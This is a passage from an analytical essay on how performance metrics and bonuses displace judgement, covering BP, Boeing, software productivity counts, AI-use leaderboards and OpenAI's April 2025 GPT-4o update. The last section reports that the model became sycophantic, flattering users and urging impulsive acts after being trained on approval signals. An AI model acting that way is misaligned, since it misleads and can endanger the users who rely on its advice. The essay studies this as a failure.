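The panel visited all five of BP's American refineries, so it could compare them, which an investigation of a single accident cannot do. None of the refineries had process safety targets in its performance contracts or bonus schemes. In 2006 the panel surveyed workers at each refinery about safety.

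| Refinery | Agree that the culture encourages raising process safety concerns | Agree that short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 95% | 83% |
| Whiting | 87% | 69% |
| Carson | 86% | 80% |
| Texas City | 72% | 56% |
| Toledo | 67% | 54% |

An organisation evidently has some ability to resist what its pay system encourages. These refineries differed more in how people treated safety than their pay formulas would explain. Cherry Point had no bonus for process safety but still had a strong safety culture, which the panel associated with an unusual degree of trust between managers and workers. The survey took place after the explosion, so it doesn't establish what people thought beforehand, and the panel found serious weaknesses at every refinery.

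BP also sent its staff a message about rewards by how it responded to the explosion. The group chief executive's 2005 bonus was 40% lower than the previous year's, although BP had just had its best financial year, and the panel thought it reasonable to see the reduction partly as a penalty. Senior refining executives received bonuses averaging 13% less than those of their peers, but the panel had too little information to conclude that BP had held them accountable. At the refinery, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three junior supervisors and placed the plant manager on paid leave.

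### A safety bonus for the year of Deepwater Horizon

Five years after Texas City, on 20 April 2010, an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people, nine of them employees of Transocean, which owned the rig and was drilling for BP. Managers from both companies were aboard that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

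In its 2011 proxy statement, which tells shareholders how much executives earn, Transocean called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". It based this claim on its recordable injury rate and a measure of how severe its incidents could have been. Safety made up a quarter of the executives' bonus formula, and they received part of the safety portion. After a public outcry, they donated that money to a fund for the victims' families.

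The claim was offensive but probably arithmetically correct. Transocean had about 18,000 employees, so the nine deaths, even if all were counted, would have raised its injury rate by only about 0.05. Slightly fewer sprains and cuts elsewhere in the company would have offset that.

The reward is documented, and the people who designed its formula had not provided for a disaster, but this case does not show that the prospect of a safety bonus affected anyone's decisions on the rig. Official investigators blamed the blowout on errors in sealing and testing the well and on poor risk management. After seven years without injuries, the crew may have been overconfident, but that is an inference from the outcome.

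### What managers say about their bonuses

As with the shuttle accidents, investigators look closely at a company's bonuses after a disaster but seldom examine bonuses at companies that haven't had a disaster. The injury rate has been the main measure of safety in American industry for nearly half a century, so most of those companies probably use it too. Accident reports therefore can't show how much an injury bonus raises the risk of a disaster.

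For their book, Sarah Maslen and Andrew Hopkins, two sociologists in Australia, talked to managers and studied bonus arrangements at eleven companies in oil, gas, chemicals, mining and other hazardous industries. They found that bonuses for financial results generally outweighed those for safety. The difference was often overwhelming for the most senior leaders, they write, and it drew their attention towards financial performance. Texas City's formula, which gave cost five times as much weight as safety, was therefore part of a wider pattern.

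It is harder to establish whether such payments change what managers do. Maslen and Hopkins (2014), in *Do incentives work?*, interviewed managers about their motives and found that money was only part of the effect. This is plausible, because a manager also learns from a measure in her performance agreement what her boss will ask about and what her colleagues will see. If she is proud of her work, she may want to do well on it even if the payment is small.

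A company that abolishes its injury bonus but still opens every meeting with the injury rate may find that its managers behave much as before. But measuring something isn't always enough to make people care about it. Texas City's process safety group kept tracking overdue actions after they were dropped from the bonus formula, and the refinery still fell behind on them. The injury rate stayed in the formula, and senior executives continued to pay attention to it.

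Interviews have a weakness here, because people can misjudge or hide their own motives. A manager who says her bonus doesn't affect her decisions about safety may sincerely believe this and be wrong, or she may not want to tell a researcher that it does. The contracts are better evidence of what companies chose to reward, but they don't show how managers responded.

Hopkins and Maslen discuss several ways to tie bonuses to the control of major hazards. One is to base them on indicators of how well a company manages the risk of catastrophe. Another, borrowed from finance, is to delay payment for some years so that executives have a stake in what happens later. Delayed payment addresses the Telos consultants' point about managers who leave before neglected equipment fails, and it might have been useful at Texas City, where few managers stayed long enough to see the consequences of their decisions.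 But many plants could go decades without a disaster even if they were badly run, so a delay of a few years would still reward some people for being lucky.

Companies may also hope to avoid these difficulties by encouraging people to value safety for its own sake. *Safety management through values* (2019) reports interviews with 41 senior managers in hazardous industries and questions whether this is a robust way to manage the risk of a major accident. BP's experience gives some reason for doubt. Its refinery managers knew the company's aspiration of "no accidents, no harm to people", but this was much less clear than their financial targets, and the Baker panel found that BP gave them no specific directions for achieving it.

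### Missile officers who needed a perfect score

A number can distort behaviour without any cash bonus if promotions depend on it. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on monthly tests on the procedures for operating nuclear missiles. Some had texted the answers to others. Investigators came across the cheating during an inquiry into illegal drugs, and eventually implicated about half of the base's missile launch officers.

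The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed they needed 100%. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, visited the missile bases and concluded that commanders had relied heavily, and sometimes entirely, on the scores to decide whom to promote. An officer who knew the procedures well and scored 94% could therefore fall behind a colleague who had seen the answers.

This is gaming, but it came after commanders had let a written test replace their judgement about who would make a good commander. That judgement depends on how someone leads a crew and copes with a fault. The test was a reasonable check that an officer knew enough to go on duty. Nearly all officers did, so they were competing over the last few marks, which made the test a poor way to rank them.

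The scores no longer showed who knew the most. They may still have been roughly right about basic competence, since more than nine in ten officers passed when the Air Force retested its missile crews that month. The Air Force removed several commanders at Malmstrom and made the tests pass or fail. If James was right about promotions, that change was sensible, because officers who could already pass would no longer gain anything by cheating for a higher score.

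The records document the cheating and show that test scores mattered to careers. James inferred from what the officers told her that the importance of the scores had caused the cheating. The officers had an interest in blaming the system, but her account explains why people would cheat on a test they could probably have passed.

### Boeing's engineers with two masters

Boeing pays some of its engineers to make decisions for its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA lacks the staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises these engineers to do some of the checking. They may have to tell their own employer that an aircraft isn't ready.

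Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In each, flight control software relying on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee includes a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey recorded employees' perceptions and can't show how often the pressure changed a decision.

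The report also documents a large financial incentive, though for the company and not for individuals. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Any feature that might lead the FAA to require this training therefore threatened a great deal of revenue. The committee's staff concluded that commercial pressure had jeopardised safety. The evidence supports that conclusion well for the programme as a whole, but nobody has traced a particular engineer's approval of the software to a bonus.

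After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, and the FAA published the panel's report in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised employees to protect them from interference. The panel thought this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate against these employees, particularly through their salaries and their ranking for temporary lay-offs. This finding does not show that any manager had done so, but an engineer who knows that an annoyed manager can affect her pay may keep quiet without being threatened.

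Boeing had another safety failure on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight. Nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel for a repair and reinstalled it without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had made the required record of its removal.

In March 2024 Boeing changed its annual bonuses. In the division that builds airliners, financial results had accounted for 75% of the formula, and safety and quality were among the goals that made up the rest. Under the new formula, safety and quality together accounted for 60%. This reverses the imbalance that Hopkins and Maslen found elsewhere and should at least make it easier for a factory manager to justify a delay, although a careful inspector's doubt about one aircraft is still hard to put into a formula.

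In its June 2025 report on the door panel, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision in removing parts and recording the work. It also criticised the FAA's oversight. It did not name bonuses as the cause.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for hundreds of breaches between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised employees to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the authorised employee had determined that the aircraft did not meet the required standards. The alleged breaches all happened before Boeing changed its bonuses, so they can't show whether the new formula has made it easier for employees to stand by such an objection.

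## What happens when software engineers are judged by output or AI use?

Software engineers leave a detailed record simply by working, whereas refineries and aircraft factories need people to write down injuries and missing bolts. The systems that store engineers' code log who changed which line and when, so a manager can count each engineer's output with almost no effort. Some large companies have recently begun to count how much each engineer uses AI as well.

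The oldest of these counts is lines of code. An engineer who replaces 400 tangled lines with 100 clear ones has probably improved the program, but a manager who ranks people by lines will put her below a colleague who pasted the same 400 lines into a second file. Many teams instead count *story points*, their own estimates of how much work each task will take. These estimates help a team plan the next fortnight, but once a manager compares engineers by their points, the engineers have a reason to estimate a three-point task at five.

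*Test coverage* is the share of code that runs during automated tests. It helps engineers find code that nobody has tested, but a test can run a line without checking that the result is right. An engineer who has to reach 90% coverage can meet that target with tests that would pass even if the program were broken.

Individual targets based on these counts also leave out the help engineers give one another. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding a flaw in a colleague's design adds nothing to their own total, which is another example of the multitask problem.

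### The argument over McKinsey's proposal

In August 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey claimed to have a better way to measure developers' productivity. McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* warns against counting lines of code or commits (saved changes), since developers can raise their commit count by submitting smaller changes more often. McKinsey's method builds on two sets of measures already common in the industry. DORA, named after a Google research team, covers how quickly and reliably a company releases software. SPACE covers satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency.

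McKinsey added four measures of its own: the time developers spend writing and testing code as opposed to releasing it, a survey that compares a company's practices with those of its peers, a score for staff skills, and a "contribution analysis" of how much each person contributes to the team's list of tasks. Nearly 20 companies had used the approach, and McKinsey reported early results that included 20–30% fewer customer-reported defects. It gave no figures for similar companies that had not used the approach, so readers cannot separate the effect of measuring from the effects of anything else the participating companies changed.

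In one of McKinsey's success stories, a company's most talented developers were spending "excessive time" on design sessions and coordination between teams, so the company changed their roles to let them write more code. That may have been the right decision, but design sessions are also where an experienced engineer is most likely to notice a problem that everyone else has missed, and an analysis of completed tasks can't show how many such problems she prevented.

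Kent Beck, who created the software method extreme programming, and Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, replied to McKinsey in a two-part article, *Measuring developer productivity*. They divide software work into effort (planning and coding), output (the finished code), outcome (what customers do differently) and impact (the revenue and other value that comes back). They argue that nearly all the metrics McKinsey added measure effort or output, which are the easiest stages to count and to game.

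Their best example comes from Facebook, where Beck worked for seven years. The company began surveying its developers about how their work was going, and for about a year the answers were useful. Then people combined the answers into a single score to follow trends. A year later the scores appeared in performance reviews, and after another year each director's score became the average of the scores beneath it. Managers began offering engineers good reviews in return for a 5. Over about three years, a measure meant to inform had turned into one that motivated, in Austin's terms.

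Orosz also describes how Uber introduced a dashboard of engineering statistics. It counted diffs, or *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a codebase that engineers submit for review before merging. Engineers began to create far more of them, but the number of lines of code did not change drastically. People were most likely dividing the same work into smaller pieces, and some managers had set monthly targets.

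In their second part, Beck and Orosz admit that rewarding outcomes also causes problems. Orosz once worked with a recruiter who got every candidate to accept an offer, when most recruiters managed 70–80%. Months after the recruiter left, several engineers complained that their bonuses were a tenth of what they had been privately guaranteed. Beck recommends asking, before creating any incentive, how a clever, motivated person would improve the number and how much damage that could cause. He advises executives to "get comfortable with your own judgement".

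Beck and Orosz called McKinsey's thinking "absurdly naive" and declined to examine its method in detail. North, in *McKinsey Developer Productivity Review*, wrote that he had seen no critic engage with the content of McKinsey's article, and set out to do so himself. Neither side had data on how often such measures help or do harm.

Beck and Orosz take the executives' question seriously. Beck remembers a meeting where the sales leaders could trace a missed target to individual salespeople, while the engineering leaders reported that some work was "slightly behind" for reasons that few others in the room could follow. His advice about judgement suits a manager who can read the code. A chief executive who can't read it has to rely on somebody else's judgement, and it is reasonable to want some check on that person.

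### What Microsoft measures

*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, May 2026) describes the system that Microsoft uses to measure the work of tens of thousands of developers. It opens by warning against relying on one number. In the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20%, but 78% of Microsoft's developers reported feeling burned out.

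EngThrive measures speed, ease and quality, and Microsoft counts a gain in one as an improvement only if the other two do not get worse. Speed is mainly the time from first planning a feature to delivering it to customers. Ease is the share of working time left for creating new things after meetings, maintenance and compliance work. For quality, Microsoft divides the number of pull requests by the number of incidents (failures that disrupt the service) and tracks how quickly teams bring an incident under control. It also uses surveys and a count of developers' "bad days" as a further check.

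Microsoft says it never uses these figures to evaluate or rank individuals, and its dashboards cover only teams of five or more. Austin thought people would discount such a promise, but the lack of individual dashboards makes it somewhat more credible, because a manager who wanted to break the promise would have to go back to the underlying logs.

Houck and colleagues expect people to game metrics, and they recommend choosing ones that do some good even when gamed. An organisation of about 4,000 developers gave new recruits a trivial first pull request so that they would submit it sooner. The time to a first pull request improved by 30%. Over the following year, those recruits made 23% more pull requests than a control group. Houck and colleagues explain that even correcting a typo requires a newcomer to set up her tools and learn how the team reviews code.

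The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for a lasting benefit is a count of pull requests, which Houck and colleagues elsewhere call a sign of activity, not an outcome. Their quality measure, pull requests per incident, has a similar weakness. A team can double it by splitting every pull request in two, or raise it by using AI to write more of them, without preventing any incidents.

In another of their cases, a target appears to have helped. In late 2025 the leaders of a division with thousands of developers decided that the fifth of its staff with the least uninterrupted time should get at least 25 hours of it a week. Teams grouped their meetings together and let people decline them. Within eight weeks, uninterrupted time had risen by 2.1 hours per developer per week, twice the rise in a control group, and bad days had fallen by 25%. Half of that fall was automatic, because too little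 uninterrupted time is one of the criteria for a bad day. Microsoft was evaluating its own system, and Houck and colleagues leave out most of the methods, so their cases are better as illustrations than as tests.

### A company that set out to double its output

A more thorough test comes from a software company that the researchers agreed not to name. It sells a customer-support platform to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed several hundred engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much engineers used them.

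*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025, before the announcement, and 44.3 in April 2026. The company had reached its target in the tenth month. Staff changes do not explain the rise, because output grew slightly more among the 246 developers who were active throughout.

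AI's contribution to this is harder to measure, because developers chose when to start using it and the early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore overstate AI's effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI. In an invented example, a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI, a rise of 30%, while coworkers whose use of AI did not change rise by 10% over the same months. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives 1.18, so the method would attribute an 18% increase to AI. The coworkers' 10% reflects everything that affected the whole company in those months, including pressure from the target.

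He and colleagues kept the 564 developers with at least three active months. According to the tools' usage logs, 451 of them had adopted AI and 113 never had. In their main estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first started using the tools, and the rest built up as she used them more.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare each adopter only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the period rather than to AI. Productive developers may also use AI more because they are writing more code, which would make the effect seem to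 grow more with use than it does. The doubling was counted directly, but AI's share of it could be anything from modest to large.

### Four checks for gaming

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law predicts problems when engineers have a public target for a number they can easily inflate. He et al. looked for these problems in four ways.

People who respond to pressure by padding their numbers can start as soon as a manager announces the target, whether or not they use AI. But output changed by only about 10% around the announcement, and most of the gain came later, after each developer started using AI.

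Next they checked whether engineers were splitting work into smaller pull requests, as seems to have happened at Uber. The median pull request instead grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

They also sorted pull requests by purpose, using titles and branch names. At April 2026 usage levels, AI adoption was associated with 2.1 times as many new features per developer and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Routine maintenance grew at about the overall rate, so developers had not simply filled their quota with easy updates.

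Some of the gain may have come from people working longer. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The extra days could account for at most a fifth of the gain.

This is real counter-evidence, because the familiar ways of inflating a count of pull requests leave traces, and He and colleagues did not find them. The incentives may partly explain this. The target applied to the whole organisation, and He and colleagues report no individual quotas or bonuses tied to it, so an engineer had less to gain from padding her own count than the Fujian factory workers had from packing faster.

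The checks are weaker at detecting padding that depends on AI. The developers who never adopted it faced the same target, but they lacked an easy way to produce large amounts of plausible code. Anyone who used AI to write features of little value would also have started when she adopted it, and her pull requests would have been long and looked like features. He and colleagues acknowledge that AI may write wordier code, that a third of the titles fitted no category, and that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. They can say with some confidence that engineers did not meet the target by splitting old work or by working much longer hours, but a count of pull requests can't show whether customers got twice as much.

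He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it was enthusiastic about AI and had plenty of new code, so they would treat its results as an upper bound for other firms. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but the rise in older ones was 12% and not statistically significant. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

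### Who read the new code

Before the target, changes usually became part of the product only after a person had looked at them. By April 2026 the company's developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown by only 50%, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

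Percentages show only part of what happened, because the number of pull requests grew so quickly. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310. Applying the percentages to these numbers gives a rough picture of what happened to each group.

| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
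| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. But the number of changes merged without any human review rose about ninefold.

The target explains some of this. It counted every merged pull request equally, whether a colleague had spent an hour reviewing it or nobody had opened it. The company had a monthly target for output but no matching target for careful review. Late in the period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The target did not displace human judgement in those cases, because the company had chosen to do without it.

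The approvals without comment are more ambiguous. A reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add. She may also click "approve" because thirty more are waiting, which is no better than signing the Nimrod's safety case without reading it. The records don't show which she did, and even a written comment is only a proxy metric for attention. There is some evidence of strain. The slowest tenth of the changes that received a written comment used to take 63 hours or more from start to finish. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through that kind of review.

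So far, the missing review has not obviously lowered quality. The proportion of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that those who merged a change labelled as written with AI were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with another feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the problems people used to catch, or perhaps much of the old reviewing had found few problems.

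A revert requires someone to notice a fault, though, and nobody checked this company's code item by item, as the inspectors did in the Fujian factories. He and colleagues had no data on faults that reached customers or on how hard the new code will be to change in a few years, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that were reverted did not rise, but the number of pull requests grew so much that reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4.

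The company also lost some of the benefits of code review beyond finding bugs. A colleague who reads a change learns how that part of the system works, so she can later object to something that would break it.

### Rankings of AI use

The software company judged its progress by what engineers produced, but other employers have made AI use itself an expectation. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools.

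The next step was to rank people by how much AI they used. AI models process text in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. Suppliers increasingly charge by the token, so an employer can easily see who uses the most. In early 2026 people in the industry began to use the word "tokenmaxxing" for driving up token use, and some executives encouraged it. Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against ‘tokenmaxxing’* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if a developer on a $500,000 salary did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

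Meta, Amazon and Uber had internal leaderboards ranking employees by AI use. Meta's seems to have been informal. An employee built it, gave the top users the title "token legends", and withdrew it after the figures leaked, according to *AI success depends on business outcomes, not usage vanity metrics*, a TechRadar column by the chief technology officer of the software company ActivTrak. By July Meta was considering limits on how many tokens its engineers could use.

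Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard tracked token use on the company's own developer platform. The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* reports that Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May and that a spokesperson confirmed this to Business Insider. CNBC reported that the company had found employees using tokens just to climb the ranking.

Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes staff who gave an AI agent unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using the technology more. The accounts are less certain because they are anonymous, and the employees quoted were describing their colleagues' behaviour and did not admit to doing it themselves. Their accounts can establish that people at Amazon thought this was happening, but not how many engineers did it.

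The evidence about performance reviews at Amazon also consists mostly of employees' fears. One employee told the newsletter Big Technology that people who did not use AI for their documents while their teammates did would end up in Focus, the company's performance management tool. A product manager there said that a written document was now "basically just a box to check". For *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed a developer whom Amazon expected to use its coding tool, although she spent much of her time correcting its output and doubted that it made her much faster. She had judged from her own work that the tool often did not help, and an engineer who acted on that judgement would have come near the bottom of a ranking by tokens used.

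Microsoft's internal guidance from August reportedly asked engineers to focus on results for customers and the business instead of maximising their use of AI. Business Standard's *Beyond tokenmaxxing* attributes this account to 404 Media and ITPro. The guidance is consistent with EngThrive, which treats token consumption as a measure of activity.

### How much of the use was real

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined a medical-device firm that required about 5,000 employees to each send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. The rule partly worked, because many people tried the assistant for the first time. But an unusual number of employees stopped right at 200, and 31% of all queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

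The firm then halved the requirement at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches that had changed with those that had not. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Useful queries did not fall by a statistically detectable amount.

Monthly sales also rose by 7% among the firm's sales staff. That is a surprisingly large gain from dropping at most 100 queries a month, about five per working day, so it would be sensible to wait for a second study before relying on the result. Some of the repeated queries may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, though the bunching at 200 is harder to explain innocently.

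These employees gamed their target much more visibly than the engineers who doubled their pull requests. Each had a personal quota, and a pointless query took almost no effort and probably went unread, whereas a pointless pull request changes a product that colleagues have to keep working. The two workplaces differ in many other ways, but an employer choosing what to count could reasonably expect more padding from a measure of AI use than from a measure of merged code.

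Token rankings did not last long, apparently in large part because of the bills. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the spending to useful features. A company that pays for every token sees the cost of gaming the rankings within weeks. Padded test coverage or a copied hazard analysis costs nothing extra until something fails, which may be why organisations tolerate them for much longer.

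After closing its leaderboard, Amazon circulated new guidance to its software engineers in September and published it on 27 October. In passages quoted in The Indian Express's *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs*, the company calls token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" ways to measure how teams use AI. It tells engineers that it is "a finding, not a failing" if AI does not help with their work, and that explaining where it does not help shows good judgement. An engineer with doubts like those of Bansal's interviewee could now cite company guidance to support them.

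The same guidance says it is "appropriate" to use these metrics "with care and judgement" when thinking about one's career and an organisation's performance. An engineer worried about her next review still has a reason to keep her numbers up, because she can't know how carefully her manager will use them.

Amazon says it would rather judge people by long-term outcomes. Marc Brooker, a senior engineer at its cloud computing division, told CNBC that the company looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to running systems (Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*). Launches are much closer to what customers pay for than tokens are, but they are still output in Beck and Orosz's terms. An engineer who persuades her team to hold a launch for three weeks while she investigates a fault will lower feature velocity.

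## How have user metrics and benchmark scores outweighed expert testers in AI development?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers were uneasy about it. The company went ahead because the update had good test scores and the users who had tried it liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

The update had made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model at the time, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them to please them. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Much of what outsiders know about the decision comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which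 OpenAI published a week after the release.

### Approval as a reward and as a test

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, engineers refine its behaviour. At OpenAI, they first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

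For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to the model's memory and data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone.

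*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as suggesting that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has just proposed a business idea, such as a cereal café, is not the best judge of whether it deserves praise.

OpenAI then tested the update with *offline evaluations*, which test an AI model on fixed tasks before users receive it. These covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and the company called them "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". The results generally looked good. Separate safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

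OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives different users different versions and compares how they behave. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used ChatGPT. Users' approval therefore counted both in training the model and in deciding whether it was ready.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 80% of users with a bad business plan approve when a model praises it, and 50% approve when it points out the flaw. A model that praises one bad plan in five and points out the flaw in the rest would get 56% approval. If training on approval leads it to praise four in five, approval rises to 74%. An A/B test would show an improvement of 18 percentage points, although the advice had become much worse.

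By Rae and Alexander's standard, such a test gives false assurance about flattery, though it could still have caught a version that users immediately disliked. Usage figures were not an independent check either, because people who enjoy flattery may also return more often.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Longer tests might help if people tire of flattery, but they would not help with people who keep enjoying it.

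### The testers who thought something was off

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has experienced model designers talk to it in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. Before one release, some of the testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between good scores and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

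The metrics displaced expert judgement here, because OpenAI had included expert testing to catch what the metrics could miss, and then based its decision on the metrics. The testers faced a difficulty like that of Roger Boisjoly, who knew before the Challenger launch that cold was bad for the seals but could not say how bad. The stakes were different, because OpenAI could withdraw an update in about a day, which made it more reasonable to release one despite some doubt.

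*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), first published in the New York Times, gives a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. User approval therefore also helped OpenAI choose the version it was about to release.

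The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a different account, saying that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true, since a team can discuss a problem on Slack without naming it in a test report, and OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If the decision-makers heard only that the tone felt odd, the objection reached them without most of its content, much as Thiokol's first recommendation to delay Challenger did. If they had read the Slack discussion, they overruled a specific warning about behaviour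 that OpenAI's own published rules discouraged.

Neither account shows who had read what. OpenAI had reason to present the warning as vague, while employees looking back may remember it as clearer than it was.

The accounts also leave some doubt about how much the daily return rate mattered. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the newspaper that tracking usage was controversial when OpenAI started in early 2023, because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used their demonstrations. By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure. But Lambert talked to people who train models' behaviour at leading AI companies and found that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He attributed the episode to an error in training and evaluation, and thought researchers naturally trust what they can measure more than a gut feeling. Perhaps the researchers who shaped the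 model were not pursuing retention, but the people choosing between finished versions still took it into account.

Nobody has shown that anyone's bonus or promotion depended on HH's results, so surrogation is at least as plausible an explanation as personal gain. People who sincerely treated users' approval as a measure of usefulness would have made the same decision.

OpenAI could also have delayed the update to build a sycophancy evaluation and check whether the testers were right. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

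### Which promises OpenAI kept

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that GPT-4o received with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. But that version, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI had again given measured improvements more weight than a fault in the model's behaviour, this time one that Altman had acknowledged.

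The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. The newspaper did not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days. A list of cases also cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis.

For a study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have harmed them, since people who are already lonely or distressed may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, a company can't assume that a high return rate means it is helping its users.

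In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about how long they stayed. It still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

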